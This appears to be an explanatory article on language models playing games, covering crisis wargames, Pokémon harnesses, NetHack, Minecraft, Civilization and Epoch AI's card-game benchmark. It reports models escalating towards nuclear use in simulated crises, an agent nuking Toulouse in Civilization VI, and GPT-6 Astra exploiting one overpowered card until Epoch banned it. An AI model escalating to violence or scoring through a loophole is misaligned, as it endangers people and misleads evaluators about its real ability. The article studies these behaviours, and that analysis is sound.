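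A more basic problem is the lack of a human control group. Payne compared his models with theories of strategy, not with people playing the same game. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that no game played only by models can provide that comparison. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they call it a "category error" to treat such games as wargames, which exist to study human judgement. Payne agrees that his study is about the psychology of machines, though he also hopes calibrated simulations could help explain human crises.

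A human control group would help but wouldn't settle how real leaders behave. Panda and Reddie note that people in wargames also seem readier to use nuclear weapons than real leaders have been. They suspect that models have picked up a similar bias from their training texts, because the classic books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. League and Dawson's peaceful games count against this being the full explanation, since models with the same kind of training compromised in them.

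### Military use

Armed forces are starting to use these tools, mostly in supporting roles. In October 2026 the US Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. In September, NATO staff had used an AI system to help write exercise material. Panda and Reddie favour uses like these, and suggest that models write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's likely responses and analyse transcripts afterwards, while people keep making the decisions.

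AI tools also carry risks in supporting roles. In November 1979 a recorded attack scenario spread beyond the headquarters of North American air defence, and American aircraft took off in response to missiles that didn't exist. Checks revealed the mistake in less than six minutes. Eurasia Review describes how AI tools could repeat the error. In its example, one assistant summarises a fictional strike, another turns the summary into a briefing without the exercise label, and a third proposes a response. An officer would then see three reports that agree because they all came from the same fictional event.

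Matlin argues that no wargame involving language models should inform plans or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that its use is safe. Until one exists, he would use open-ended wargames to look for failures in models that might influence decisions.

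## Pokémon as a public test of long play

Payne's longest simulated crisis lasted 40 turns, but a language model needs thousands of decisions to finish a Pokémon game. Something it overlooks on the first day can block its progress weeks later.

In Pokémon Red and Blue (1996), the player explores a cartoon world, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The player must beat eight "gym leaders" to earn the badges needed to enter Victory Road, a cave of puzzles that leads to the final battles. FireRed (2004) is a remake of Red, while Crystal, Emerald and Sapphire begin in other regions.

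### Why a children's game became a test

In February 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red on the live video site Twitch. He wanted to see how Claude handled very long tasks, as he explained in Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*. Ordinary benchmarks consist of separate questions, but Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University argues in Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence* that Pokémon shows whether a model keeps moving towards a goal, which is closer to what people now want from AI.

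The badges give a clear measure of progress, and mistakes are rarely permanent because a player who loses a battle returns to an earlier safe place and tries again. Even a player who moves at random may finish with enough steps, so the number of steps a model takes matters as much as whether it finishes. The streams also showed failures that a company's highlights would have left out, such as a model walking into the same wall for days.

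### How a model plays

The simplest well-documented harness is the one that the blogger Qingze Hu built in July 2026 and described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. It works like this:

1. The harness sends the model a screenshot and the model's own notes.
2. The model works out what is on the screen, decides what to do and presses up to five buttons in a row.
3. An emulator, a program that imitates the game console, carries out the presses. The harness waits for the picture to stop changing before it takes the next screenshot.
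4. When the model learns something worth keeping, it rewrites its notes.
5. Every 20 turns, the model writes a summary that replaces the conversation so far, screenshots included. The notes survive unchanged.

Most harnesses add more, because earlier models could not reliably tell a path from a wall from the pixels alone. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared the main harnesses as they stood in mid-2025. The table also includes Hu's harness for contrast.

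| Harness | What the model receives | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, location, walkable tiles, team's condition | Pathfinder | Summaries in files, knowledge base |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, location, team, money, tile colours | Buttons, a small map that the model builds | Goal list, notepad |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, positions of objects, which tiles are passable | Pathfinding agent, running code, tools that the model writes | Notepad, map markers |
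| PokéAgent | Screenshot, map, team, items | Pathfinder and separate agents for battles, puzzles, getting unstuck and checking goals | Knowledge base, recent actions |
| Hu, July 2026 | Screenshot | Buttons | Notepad, summaries |

For a time, the Claude stream also had a critic, a second copy of Claude that reviewed the first one's actions and tried to stop it from getting stuck. The three streams paused the game while the model thought, but PokéAgent's speed contest kept the game running, so a slow model lost time.

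### From Viridian Forest to the Hall of Fame

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model on the stream, took about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. Gemini 2.5 Pro got further, finishing Blue in May 2025 on a stream that Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, had started on 28 March. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), states that Zhang changed the harness during this first run whenever the model had difficulty, so the victory was partly his. Karten and colleagues report that a complete Gemini run of Blue took about 406 hours.

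OpenAI's o3 also finished Red, and in August 2025 GPT-5 finished it in 6,470 steps. TechRadar reported in a headline that this was half the time the previous ChatGPT model had taken. By early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had finished Crystal, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had completed runs of Crystal and Emerald.

Claude took longer to finish Pokémon Red. The LessWrong post *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* (May 2026) describes attempts by three versions of Claude Opus. Opus 4.5 took about 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, including 29,000 to reach the Silph Co. office building, about 50,000 to get through it, 8,000 for the Safari Zone and 112,000 for a mansion full of switches. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in 30,000 steps, then spent months on the boulder puzzles inside. Opus 4.7 solved them and finished the game in May 2026.

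These step counts can't be used to rank the models because the GPT and Claude streams defined a step differently, and Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses per step than its predecessors. A viewer commenting on the LessWrong post suspected that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed with almost no harness. It used only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Anthropic published no step count, cost or number of attempts, so Hu tested the claim on a Chinese translation of the game. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, and the run cost $65.40. This supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game, but the opening doesn't include the mazes where earlier models got stuck.

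### How the times compare with people's

Gemini spent 406 hours on Blue, about 16 times the 25 hours that Hu gives for a person playing FireRed, though much of Gemini's total was thinking time with the game frozen. Hu's run with Fable 5 lasted 6 hours 45 minutes and, by his estimate, covered a tenth of the main story. At that pace Fable 5 would need about 67 hours to finish it, and it would probably slow down in the later mazes.

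*SpeedrunBench* (2026), published in October, counts frames of play, so its results do not depend on how developers define a step. Claude Opus 5 won the first badge in Pokémon Blue after 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. Moonshot's Kimi K3 never reached the badge. The human record is about 40,435 frames. At the Game Boy's rate of roughly 60 frames a second, Opus 5 played for about 45 minutes and the record holder for 11. Record holders practise a route for years, so a model that takes four times as long could still be faster than most people.

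The best figures for ordinary players come from Pokémon Emerald, where Karten and colleagues found that average players took 1 hour 22 minutes to reach and beat the first gym leader, and a top speedrunner took 18 minutes. The fastest language model on their own harness, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes. They had not tested the models of mid-2026.

### Misread screens

HK01's *小孩輕鬆通關AI竟卡關Pokémon四天* reported that Opus 4.5 once circled a gym for four days without realising that one of its Pokémon had to cut down a tree in the way. In Silph Co., it often failed to see the key card it needed, which lay on the floor, and sometimes mistook the card for an irrelevant character.

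It isn't always clear that poor vision caused a failure. The LessWrong post blames poor vision for Opus 4.6's failure in Victory Road, where the player must push boulders onto floor switches. But one commenter who had watched the run noticed that the model saw the odd-looking switch tile and sometimes guessed what it was, though it usually dismissed the tile as decoration and went back to pushing boulders at random. A player looking for somewhere to put a boulder should have tried the one tile that looked different, so better vision alone would not have been enough.

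### False beliefs that the notes preserved

A mistake in the notes can do more damage than a misread screen, because the model rereads its notes every turn. In one of Hu's early runs, a small model wrote in its notes that movement failed in every direction. It then relied on that note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. He added a rule that the model should treat its notes as past guesses and test them again, especially any note that the game has frozen.

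Karten and colleagues call the same pattern in Claude models a "memory corruption cascade", in which the model followed a false statement for long stretches once it had entered the record. The stream's prompt may have made this worse. It told Claude to rely on its knowledge base instead of its own knowledge of the game, according to the explainer *claude plays pokemon*. That instruction guards against half-remembered walkthroughs, but it also makes Claude more likely to trust a false note.

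Models also delete correct information from their notes. Opus 4.6 wrote down what a Victory Road switch looked like, which helped it with the next puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files.

Newer models keep better records. Hu cites an Anthropic engineering post in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 had filled 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and kept ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

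### Loops and "panic"

Models often repeat an action that has just failed, and how they do this differs by model family. Karten and colleagues saw Gemini models swing between contradictory goals, while GPT models stuck to a poor plan for hours or days. In battles with a time limit, Qwen models kept recalculating damage and rechecking even basic facts, such as how effective water is against fire, until they ran out of time to choose.

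Opus 4.7 was quicker to notice that it was stuck, but it also changed course too readily, leaving puzzles it could have solved and wasting steps walking between them.

Google used "panic" to describe a drop in the quality of Gemini's reasoning when its Pokémon fainted in battle. Karten and colleagues saw something similar in weaker models, which made further mistakes after a small tactical error and lost battles they could still have won. "Panic" here describes how the models played and is not evidence that they felt anything.

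### Specialised agents in the PokéAgent Challenge

The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested language models and specialised agents on the same tasks. In the speed contest, teams had to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, and six of the 22 teams did.

| Player | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | | 18 min |
| Heatz (1st) | Networks trained from scripts that a language model wrote | 40 min |
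| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | Reinforcement learning | 1 h 15 min |
| Average human player | | 1 h 22 min |
| Anthonys (3rd) | Language model with pathfinding | 1 h 29 min |
| Deepest (5th) | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guidebook and pathfinding | 2 h 4 min |

Heatz used a language model before the run instead of during it. The model split the route into subgoals, each with a test for success, and wrote a script to reach each one. When a script failed, the model read the log and revised it. Neural networks then learned to imitate the working scripts, and reinforcement learning found shorter routes and faster ways through menus. The agent didn't have to stop and reason, which saved a lot of time because the game never paused. Deepest's agent needed only 649 actions, compared with Heatz's 1,608, but it took three times as long.

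Reinforcement learning alone is fragile over a long game. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, describe agents that got stuck in loops, kept opening menus or wandered. They designed their own system only to leave the player's house, find tall grass and win the first battle.

The specialists' lead was clearer in battles between two players, where each side's team is partly hidden. Agents based on reinforcement learning or search took all 16 places in the final brackets. The organisers' strongest agents were competitive with top human players, though not superhuman. Language models sometimes ran out of time, so these results understate how well they reason.

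One benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.77 with battle results across the 16 models Karten and colleagues compared, so their conclusion that battling is nearly unrelated to what standard benchmarks measure is too strong. Liu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *PokéAI*, had found a strong link between a model's battle results and its general ranking, though their battles were against wild Pokémon, which are much easier.

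### How much belongs to the harness

A good harness can get a very weak player through the game. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reported that Jev, a program that is not a language model, finished Red in September 2026. Jev never saw the screen and only picked from a list of options, while Claude Opus 5 read the logs and adjusted the options when Jev got stuck. The harness went through 474 recorded changes, most of them in response to a failure. When another developer let Jev choose the buttons directly, it never left the first town.

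The language models of 2025 depended on their harnesses too. Karten and colleagues found that leading models made practically no progress in *Pokémon Emerald* without one. Harnesses built for coding also failed, even with models that succeeded on the game-specific harness. *PokéChamp* (2025) added a search program to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then won 64% of its battles against the best earlier bot, which used the far larger GPT-4o.

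Models perform very differently even with the same harness. *Orak* (2025) tested several models on the same Pokémon Red set-up, with three trials each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9, GPT-4o 38.9 and o3-mini 0. Adding modules for reflection and planning raised GPT-4o's score only from 33.3 to 38.9, well within the variation between trials.

The harness therefore explains much of the difference between the 2025 streams, but not the progress since then, because results improved while harnesses shrank. By about March 2026 Gemini had finished Blue with a harness comparable to Claude's, without the ready-made map data and puzzle-solving agents of its first run, though it could still write its own pathfinding code. Fable 5 then managed with screenshots and notes. Opus 4.7's win is a less clear case, because Hershey had removed the critic and some hints but added a zoom tool,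 stored screenshots and longer button sequences.

### How much the models had memorised

Part of the models' improvement may come from better recall of the game. Fable 5 was prompted not to rely on memory in Hu's FireRed run, but at turn 78 it wrote that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel", an item that didn't appear in the game until turn 219. In Crystal, with the same harness, the model spent 763 turns and several restarts without getting past the first route.

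Hu then gave Fable 5 a fan-made game from January 2026 that has few guides to learn from. *The Brave Wanderer* reports that in 2,000 turns the model covered what would take a person 40 to 60 minutes, compared with 2.5 to 3 hours in FireRed. It used the word "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed. It walked past a healing centre at turn 456, received an errand there at turn 1,570 and was still guessing at its location at turn 1,968. The fan-made game also has harder mazes, so memory of FireRed may not explain the whole gap. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that in August the model played the third game Hu gave it faster than FireRed, and Hu judged that it remembered Sapphire's region just as well.

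### Separating the three

A controlled comparison would vary the model, the harness and the map independently. It could use Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, Hu's harness and PokéAgent's, and FireRed with its original map and with the rearranged towns and routes that Hu plans to try. Each combination would need several runs, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 took anywhere from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes on the same PokéAgent harness. Five runs of each of the eight combinations to the first badge would cost about $2,600 at the price of Hu's run.

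The game should pause while the model thinks, and the score should count both frames and button presses. If Opus 5 beat Opus 4.5 by a similar margin on both harnesses, the gain would come from the model rather than the harness. If its lead vanished on the rearranged map, most of that gain would have come from remembering the original map. People who have never played Pokémon should also try the rearranged map, because nobody knows how long it would take them.

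## NetHack, Minecraft and Civilization

In NetHack, Minecraft and Civilization, an early choice can help or hurt the player thousands of moves later, whereas a Pokémon player who loses a battle can heal and try again. The three games also lack the kind of story that leads a Pokémon player from town to town, so a model has to set most of its own intermediate goals.

### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. The player fights down through dozens of levels to find an amulet, then has to escape with it. Death is permanent, so eating the wrong thing can end a game that has lasted for days. The program generates new levels for every game, so a player can't memorise the map the way Claude Fable 5 seems to have memorised the one in Pokémon FireRed. Many of the rules are hidden. A player may have to drink a potion to learn that it causes paralysis, but can then throw the next one at a monster.

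In 2021 the NeurIPS conference hosted a NetHack competition open to any kind of program. Scripted bots beat neural networks by a wide margin, though none came close to winning the game. A programmer can write a rule such as "retreat when health is low" in one line, while a network has to learn it by dying many times in the game.

One might expect language models to do better than those networks, because they have read about the game and can answer questions about its rules and good strategy. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could use this knowledge in NetHack and five easier games. On each turn, the model received a text description of its surroundings and its recent history, limited to 16 observations, and named one action. For NetHack, it also received a map drawn in keyboard characters. If the action was invalid, the harness notified the model and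 carried out a default move.

Scores ran from 0 to 100. For NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues built their own measure of progress from game data, because in-game points are a poor guide to progress. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with average progress of about 1.6%, almost three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came second. Across all six games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6% and GPT-4o 32.3%. No model solved any of the box-pushing puzzles, which one wrong push can make impossible.

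Models often died from dangers they knew about. GPT-4o kept eating rotten food, although it correctly described the risk when asked. Models also left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game, although they recognised in a separate conversation that this was a terrible move. Some died from overeating even though the prompt had warned them about it.

The harness made planning unnecessarily hard. A NetHack game can last 100,000 turns, but the models saw only 16 observations at a time and kept no notes. A notebook like the one in Hu's Pokémon harness might have helped them explore, since they often searched the same rooms again in the simpler games. But the lack of a long memory doesn't explain mistakes such as eating rotten food.

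Paglieri and colleagues tested models that are now two years old, so the scores are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform. An October 2026 textbook chapter on the benchmark, in *Agentic Large Language Models*, still tells students not to expect a high NetHack score from their agents, but this is a teacher's expectation rather than a measurement.

### Minecraft

In Minecraft, the player gathers materials from a world of blocks and turns them into tools. The player needs wooden tools to mine stone, stone tools to mine iron, and iron tools to mine diamonds. A player who wants diamonds must therefore work backwards from that goal to a long list of smaller tasks.

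The best-known language-model agent for the game is Voyager, which researchers at Nvidia and several universities built on GPT-4 in 2023. It worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's position and belongings, such as making a stone pickaxe.
2. It wrote a short program to do the task.
3. The harness ran the program and returned any errors, along with the new state of the game.
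4. GPT-4 revised the program until a second GPT-4 prompt judged that the task was complete.
5. The harness saved the working program in a library, and later programs could reuse it.

Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents, travelled 2.3 times as far and reached some tool milestones up to 15.3 times faster. Its library of programs was an unusually reliable kind of memory because a broken program usually fails the next time it runs, while a false belief in a model's notes can mislead it for days, as happened in Pokémon.

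These gains are weaker evidence of long-range planning than they seem. Voyager's goal was to discover as many new things as possible, so it could succeed by choosing one manageable task after another. It also played through programming commands, so it never had to navigate by looking at the screen.

Paglieri and colleagues thought Minecraft test environments needed too much computing power for a widely usable benchmark, so they included Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Models could gather wood, make tools, find water and fight, but they didn't learn to build shelters to protect themselves at night. A shelter uses up materials during the day but is useful only after dark, so a model that deals only with its current needs will not build one.

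### Civilization with the tactics handed over

Almost every turn in Civilization involves this kind of trade-off. *SAGA* (2026) explains that research, armies, buildings and new settlements all depend on the productivity of the player's cities, so putting more into one leaves less for the others. A new city brings benefits over the next hundred turns, while an army may be needed in five. The final score comes only after hundreds of turns and gives little indication of which decisions contributed to it.

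Researchers long simplified Civilization to make it manageable. *Terra Nova* (2025) describes a 2010 program for Civilization IV that chose among four scripted styles of play, and a 2011 program for Civilization II that combined search with reading the manual but could pursue only one type of victory. *CivRealm* (2024) let language models play Freeciv, an open-source relative of Civilization II. The paper argued that the game suited them because turns leave time to think and diplomacy is in words. But the agents struggled with defence and with balancing their economies, and they rarely survived a full game.

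*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divided the work of playing Civilization V between a language model and the game's built-in AI. It used Vox Populi, a popular player-made modification that greatly improves the computer opponents. Every turn, the model received a report on the whole game and set the overall strategy: which victory to aim for, what to research, and how aggressive to be. The built-in AI then moved the units and ran the cities. A player may have ten cities and 50 units by the middle of a game, so having the model make every decision would take at least ten times as many requests.

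The built-in AI also chose the strategy in 919 of the 2,327 games, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B chose it in 983 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 in 425. Each game lasted about 375 turns and included three opponents run by the built-in AI.

After adjusting for civilization strength, GPT-OSS won 2.7 percentage points less often than the built-in AI (p = 0.18), and GLM won 1.6 points less often (p = 0.53). Chen and colleagues call this a statistical tie. The p-value for GPT-OSS implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5 points worse to 1 point better. An average player in a four-player game wins 25% of the time, so the data don't rule out a disadvantage of about a quarter of the average win rate.

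The built-in AI changed strategy 52 times per 100 turns, compared with 34 for GPT-OSS and 14 for GLM. Chen and colleagues call the models' lower rates "stubbornness", but the built-in AI changed course about every other turn, so the comparison is weak evidence that the models changed too rarely. They have better evidence of poor judgement from individual games, in which a model sometimes adopted a strategy meant for finishing off a beaten enemy when it was losing the war itself.

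Such a close result might only show that strategy hardly matters when the same program handles the tactics. To test this, the same team (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later ran 307 games of Civilization V with seven language models and eight players per game. They also had a baseline strategist play 50 games, choosing technologies and policies at random and leaving every other setting at its default.

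The result of a game with eight players and one winner gives little information, so the researchers estimated each player's chance of winning on every turn. They trained neural networks on finished games to predict the winner from 23 features, such as each player's share of cities, technologies and votes. They averaged each player's chances, giving later turns more weight, and compared the averages to produce Elo-style ratings, with the built-in AI set at 1,500.

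The empty strategist rated 1,339, which is 161 points below the built-in AI. At that gap, the built-in AI would finish ahead about 72% of the time, so strategy matters, although even a random strategist does fairly well with good tactics. All the models beat the empty strategist. Of the 14 combinations of model and set-up, four were level with the built-in AI, led by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 1,503, and none was reliably better.

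The estimates measure how good a player's position is, not whether the player wins. In 146 of 551 Civilization V games, the standings had to be corrected because the eventual winner had not been the strongest player over the whole game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also unlucky to play often against a copy of itself, because it committed to a science victory in nearly 90% of its 28 games and the two copies were then competing for the same victory.

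### Civilization VI with no help

A different team, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, gave models control of every unit and city in Civilization VI. Their benchmark is also called CivBench but has little else in common with the other one. A model plays using 76 tools, which the developers connected to the game through a debugging port. It can, for example, list its units or order a city to build a library. Ordinary code turns the game's responses into text, without help from another language model.

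Between 2 and 18 April 2026, four models completed 23 valid games against the built-in AI:

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats with a detectable warning | Warnings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three wins were science victories on the standard map. On a harder map that allowed only military victory, the models lost all four games. Andrews and colleagues say that these results cannot be used to rank the models, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.53). Running more games would be slow and expensive, since each takes two to eight hours and costs between $31 and $229.

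The models did fairly well at routine growth. Every model received a playbook of instructions, which recommended four or five cities by turn 100. Claude and GPT averaged 4.7, and Gemini averaged 4.0. Their empires were often respectable, but a rival usually won first.

### Two bombs on Toulouse

Wilkinson's *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* gives an example of this from one game. By the middle of the game, the agent had the best trade network on the map and alliances on every border. It was close to a diplomatic victory, which a player achieves mainly by collecting points in votes of the game's world congress.

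France, meanwhile, was spreading its culture. A player wins a cultural victory by attracting more foreign tourists than any rival has domestic tourists, and French tourism grew for about a hundred turns before the agent noticed. By then it was too late to stop France peacefully. All the agent's other countermeasures failed, and on turn 305 it dropped two nuclear weapons on the French city of Toulouse.

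The agent missed a cultural threat from France for a hundred turns. It finally responded, but France won in a different way. Wilkinson reports that the tools the agent had built to respond didn't work, so the software was partly to blame.

In another game, the agent played India and built a dominant lead in science while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had a tool for tracking religions and had standing instructions to use it.

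### What the model never asked

Andrews and colleagues measured this failure with a "proactive monitoring rate", the share of tool calls that models used to check on the wider game, such as diplomacy, religion or rivals' progress towards victory. The measure leaves out housekeeping calls such as ending the turn. The rate ranged from 1.0% to 2.1%. Models checked progress towards victory only four to ten times in a whole game, and they didn't check more often as the end approached.

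A low rate of checking isn't necessarily a mistake, because every check uses time and space in the model's limited memory. Missed warnings are better evidence of a mistake. In all 20 defeats, a check would have shown a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the model made no such check during the last 20 turns.

But in the other 12 defeats, the model checked and still lost. Twenty turns may be too little time to stop a rival that has been building up for a hundred, as France had before the bombing of Toulouse. The model may also have lost some of these games whatever it did. Nobody knows how many of the eight missed warnings would have changed the result if the model had noticed them.

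The models' playbook included a warning about this weakness: "You only know what you explicitly query." It recommended checks for all six kinds of victory, including those the models weren't pursuing. The models still didn't check on time.

### Plans left undone

Every turn, the models also wrote a diary with a section for concrete actions over the next five to ten turns. Andrews and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the commitments in a selection of entries and label each as carried out, partly carried out or not carried out. They then calculated a score:

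score = (carried out + ½ × partly carried out) / all commitments

A model that made ten commitments, kept four and partly kept three would score (4 + 1.5)/10, or 55%. A person who labelled 100 commitments independently agreed with Haiku on 92. The scores depend on how long the models had to act:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
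| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

Scores rose when the models had more time, so some of the unfinished work was just late. But after 20 turns, the models had done nothing about 27.5% of their commitments. One of these was "Check victory progress", and neglecting it is an example of both failures.

The score counts a dropped plan as a failure even when dropping it is sensible, such as when a model plans to found a city and an enemy army then occupies the site. The data also cover only 142 commitments from 13 games. Claude had the lowest score but two of the three wins, so there is no sign yet that keeping more commitments leads to more wins.

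The gap resembles the one in NetHack, where models ate food they had just recognized as rotten, but the causes may differ. A Civilization model may write a good plan and make dozens of tool calls before it is time to act on it, so it has more chance to lose track of the plan. No experiment has yet shown whether models forget their plans, change them or ignore them.

### Do better interfaces cure the failures?

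The Civilization studies differ in how much the harness does for the model:

| Set-up | How the model learns about the game | What the model controls | Result against the built-in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilization V, four players, 2025 | Full report every turn | Overall strategy | Roughly level |
| Civilization V, eight players, 2026 | Full report, or a shorter one with written briefings | Overall strategy | Four of 14 combinations level, none clearly better |
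| Civilization VI, 2026 | Only what it asks for | Every unit and city | 3 wins in 23 games |

In the first two set-ups, the model doesn't have to ask for information and another program carries out its decisions, so there is little room for either failure. Models did much better in these set-ups, but the comparison is rough because the games, models and opponents all differ, and much of the success is due to the built-in AI.

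A model may interpret even a full report poorly. The models that attacked while losing their wars had information about the military situation. Chen and colleagues also found that models couldn't make good use of map coordinates. Some spent heavily on wars with distant enemies who posed no real threat.

The Civilization V team's 2026 study includes the closest thing to a controlled test of an interface. It compared giving the model the full report with giving it briefings in which GPT-OSS-120B summarised the details of cities, armies and events. The model could tell GPT-OSS-120B what to concentrate on. The briefings raised Kimi K2.5 by 67 points and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 by 75, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 99.

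Sonnet's drop may come from the briefings, since a weaker model wrote them and may have left out details Sonnet could have used. The drop is also less certain than the other two results because Sonnet played only 28 games. Extra information had mixed effects in the older games too. When Paglieri and colleagues added pictures to the text descriptions, GPT-4o's average score fell from 32.3% to 22.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose slightly.

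The briefings changed how the information was presented, but both versions delivered it automatically. The untested remedy for Civilization VI is a harness that reports every rival's progress on a schedule and keeps a list of unfinished commitments in view. It would prevent missed warnings by design, so its effect should be measured in wins. Showing that it raised the win rate from the 13% seen in the 23 games to 30% would take about 90 games with it and 90 without. At the first study's rates, those games would cost between $5,600 and $41,000.

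*SAGA* describes a more ambitious approach that changes how the model plans in games such as Civilization. During a game, a feedback loop regularly sets goals that the agent can measure before the final score is known. After each game, the loop identifies which decisions led to the result, so the agent can use those lessons in the next game. But in the Civilization VI diaries, models already had to write concrete plans every turn and left many of them undone, so intermediate goals may not be enough on their own.

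## Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it repeatedly

Language models are trained on text about chess, poker, Pokémon and Civilization, so recall may explain part of a good result in any of them. An obscure game removes most of that help. If a model plays one many times and its scores rise, it must be working out for itself how to play well. Epoch AI's Earthborne Rangers benchmark, EBR-bench, tests this over many hours of play, and ARC-AGI-3 does so over a much shorter span with a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions.

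### How EBR-bench works

In Earthborne Rangers, the player builds a 24-card deck before each playthrough, then spends five in-game days completing missions, earning rewards and triggering notable events. Epoch AI counts 21 such objectives and leaves the model to discover them. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

The deck also serves as the player's health and clock. Creatures and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula, which assumes that the player also uses up one card each round:

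rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert who takes 0.6 fatigue per round gets 15 rounds a day. A random player takes 3.5 per round and gets only 5.3 rounds, which is too few to achieve much.

The model has the rulebook, a card database, a map and a folder for notes. In the current version, it plays the game ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. Epoch repeats this sequence five times for each model.

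### No gain from practice in July

At the July 2026 launch, models played the game 10 or 30 times, and Epoch averaged their results over the final fifth of the playthroughs. Over 30 playthroughs, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were about a year older, but only because they started higher.

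Epoch AI attributed the models' weak play mainly to poor tactics. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round, so their days lasted about 7.7 rounds, half as long as an expert's. They often pursued objectives while creatures were still adding to their fatigue, and left useful cards unplayed.

The models also explored too little. Epoch sorted decks into 32 broad types and estimated that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. A model with 24 practice games could have tried most of the types once. Instead, each model used a single type for at least half of its practice games. Opus 4.8 tried only about a fifth to a quarter as many decks as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through its last four practice games to get to the scored ones.

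Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained well short of the expert even with these good notes, so poor note-taking was only part of the problem. A later guide, which recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to follow, helped more.

### Thirteen people and one powerful card

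Epoch's first human benchmark was one player's recollection of a near-perfect game. For a better comparison, it recruited 15 people from its staff's personal and professional networks between mid-July and mid-August. Two dropped out early, and the other 13 played through a text interface with the same information as the models. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for a score of 10 and a 50% bonus for a score of 15. It labelled the lower threshold "better than AI", which suggests models were then scoring below 10.

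The best participant completed all 21 objectives. The participants had varied experience with games, but all 13 came from the designers' networks, so their median may not represent the general public well.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored a perfect 21 in more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*. It used one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it could be. Epoch banned the card on 22 September and re-ran Astra and three other recent models without it. In Epoch's tests, several models other than Astra scored about as well without the card as with it.

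Leading models now score above the median human participant on average, and some runs match the best participant. The human scores date from before the card was banned, and the best participant had used it, so comparing models with that participant now slightly favours the human.

Epoch banned the card because it wanted to test more than whether a model could find "one weird trick". Finding one is still a strategic achievement, and strong card game players look for such tricks. But it doesn't prove that Astra learned from practice, because a model that reads the card database carefully could spot the trick before its first game.

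Epoch measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two and must do its best immediately. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October it was two or three objectives for several leading models and five for Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain. Epoch ran few repetitions and tried several settings, so the figure of five probably overstates the typical gain.

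Epoch measures human learning differently, as a person's score on their last two playthroughs minus their score on the first two. People knew the early games didn't count, which could exaggerate their improvement, though Epoch saw nobody treat those games as throwaways.

### How notes and compaction limit learning

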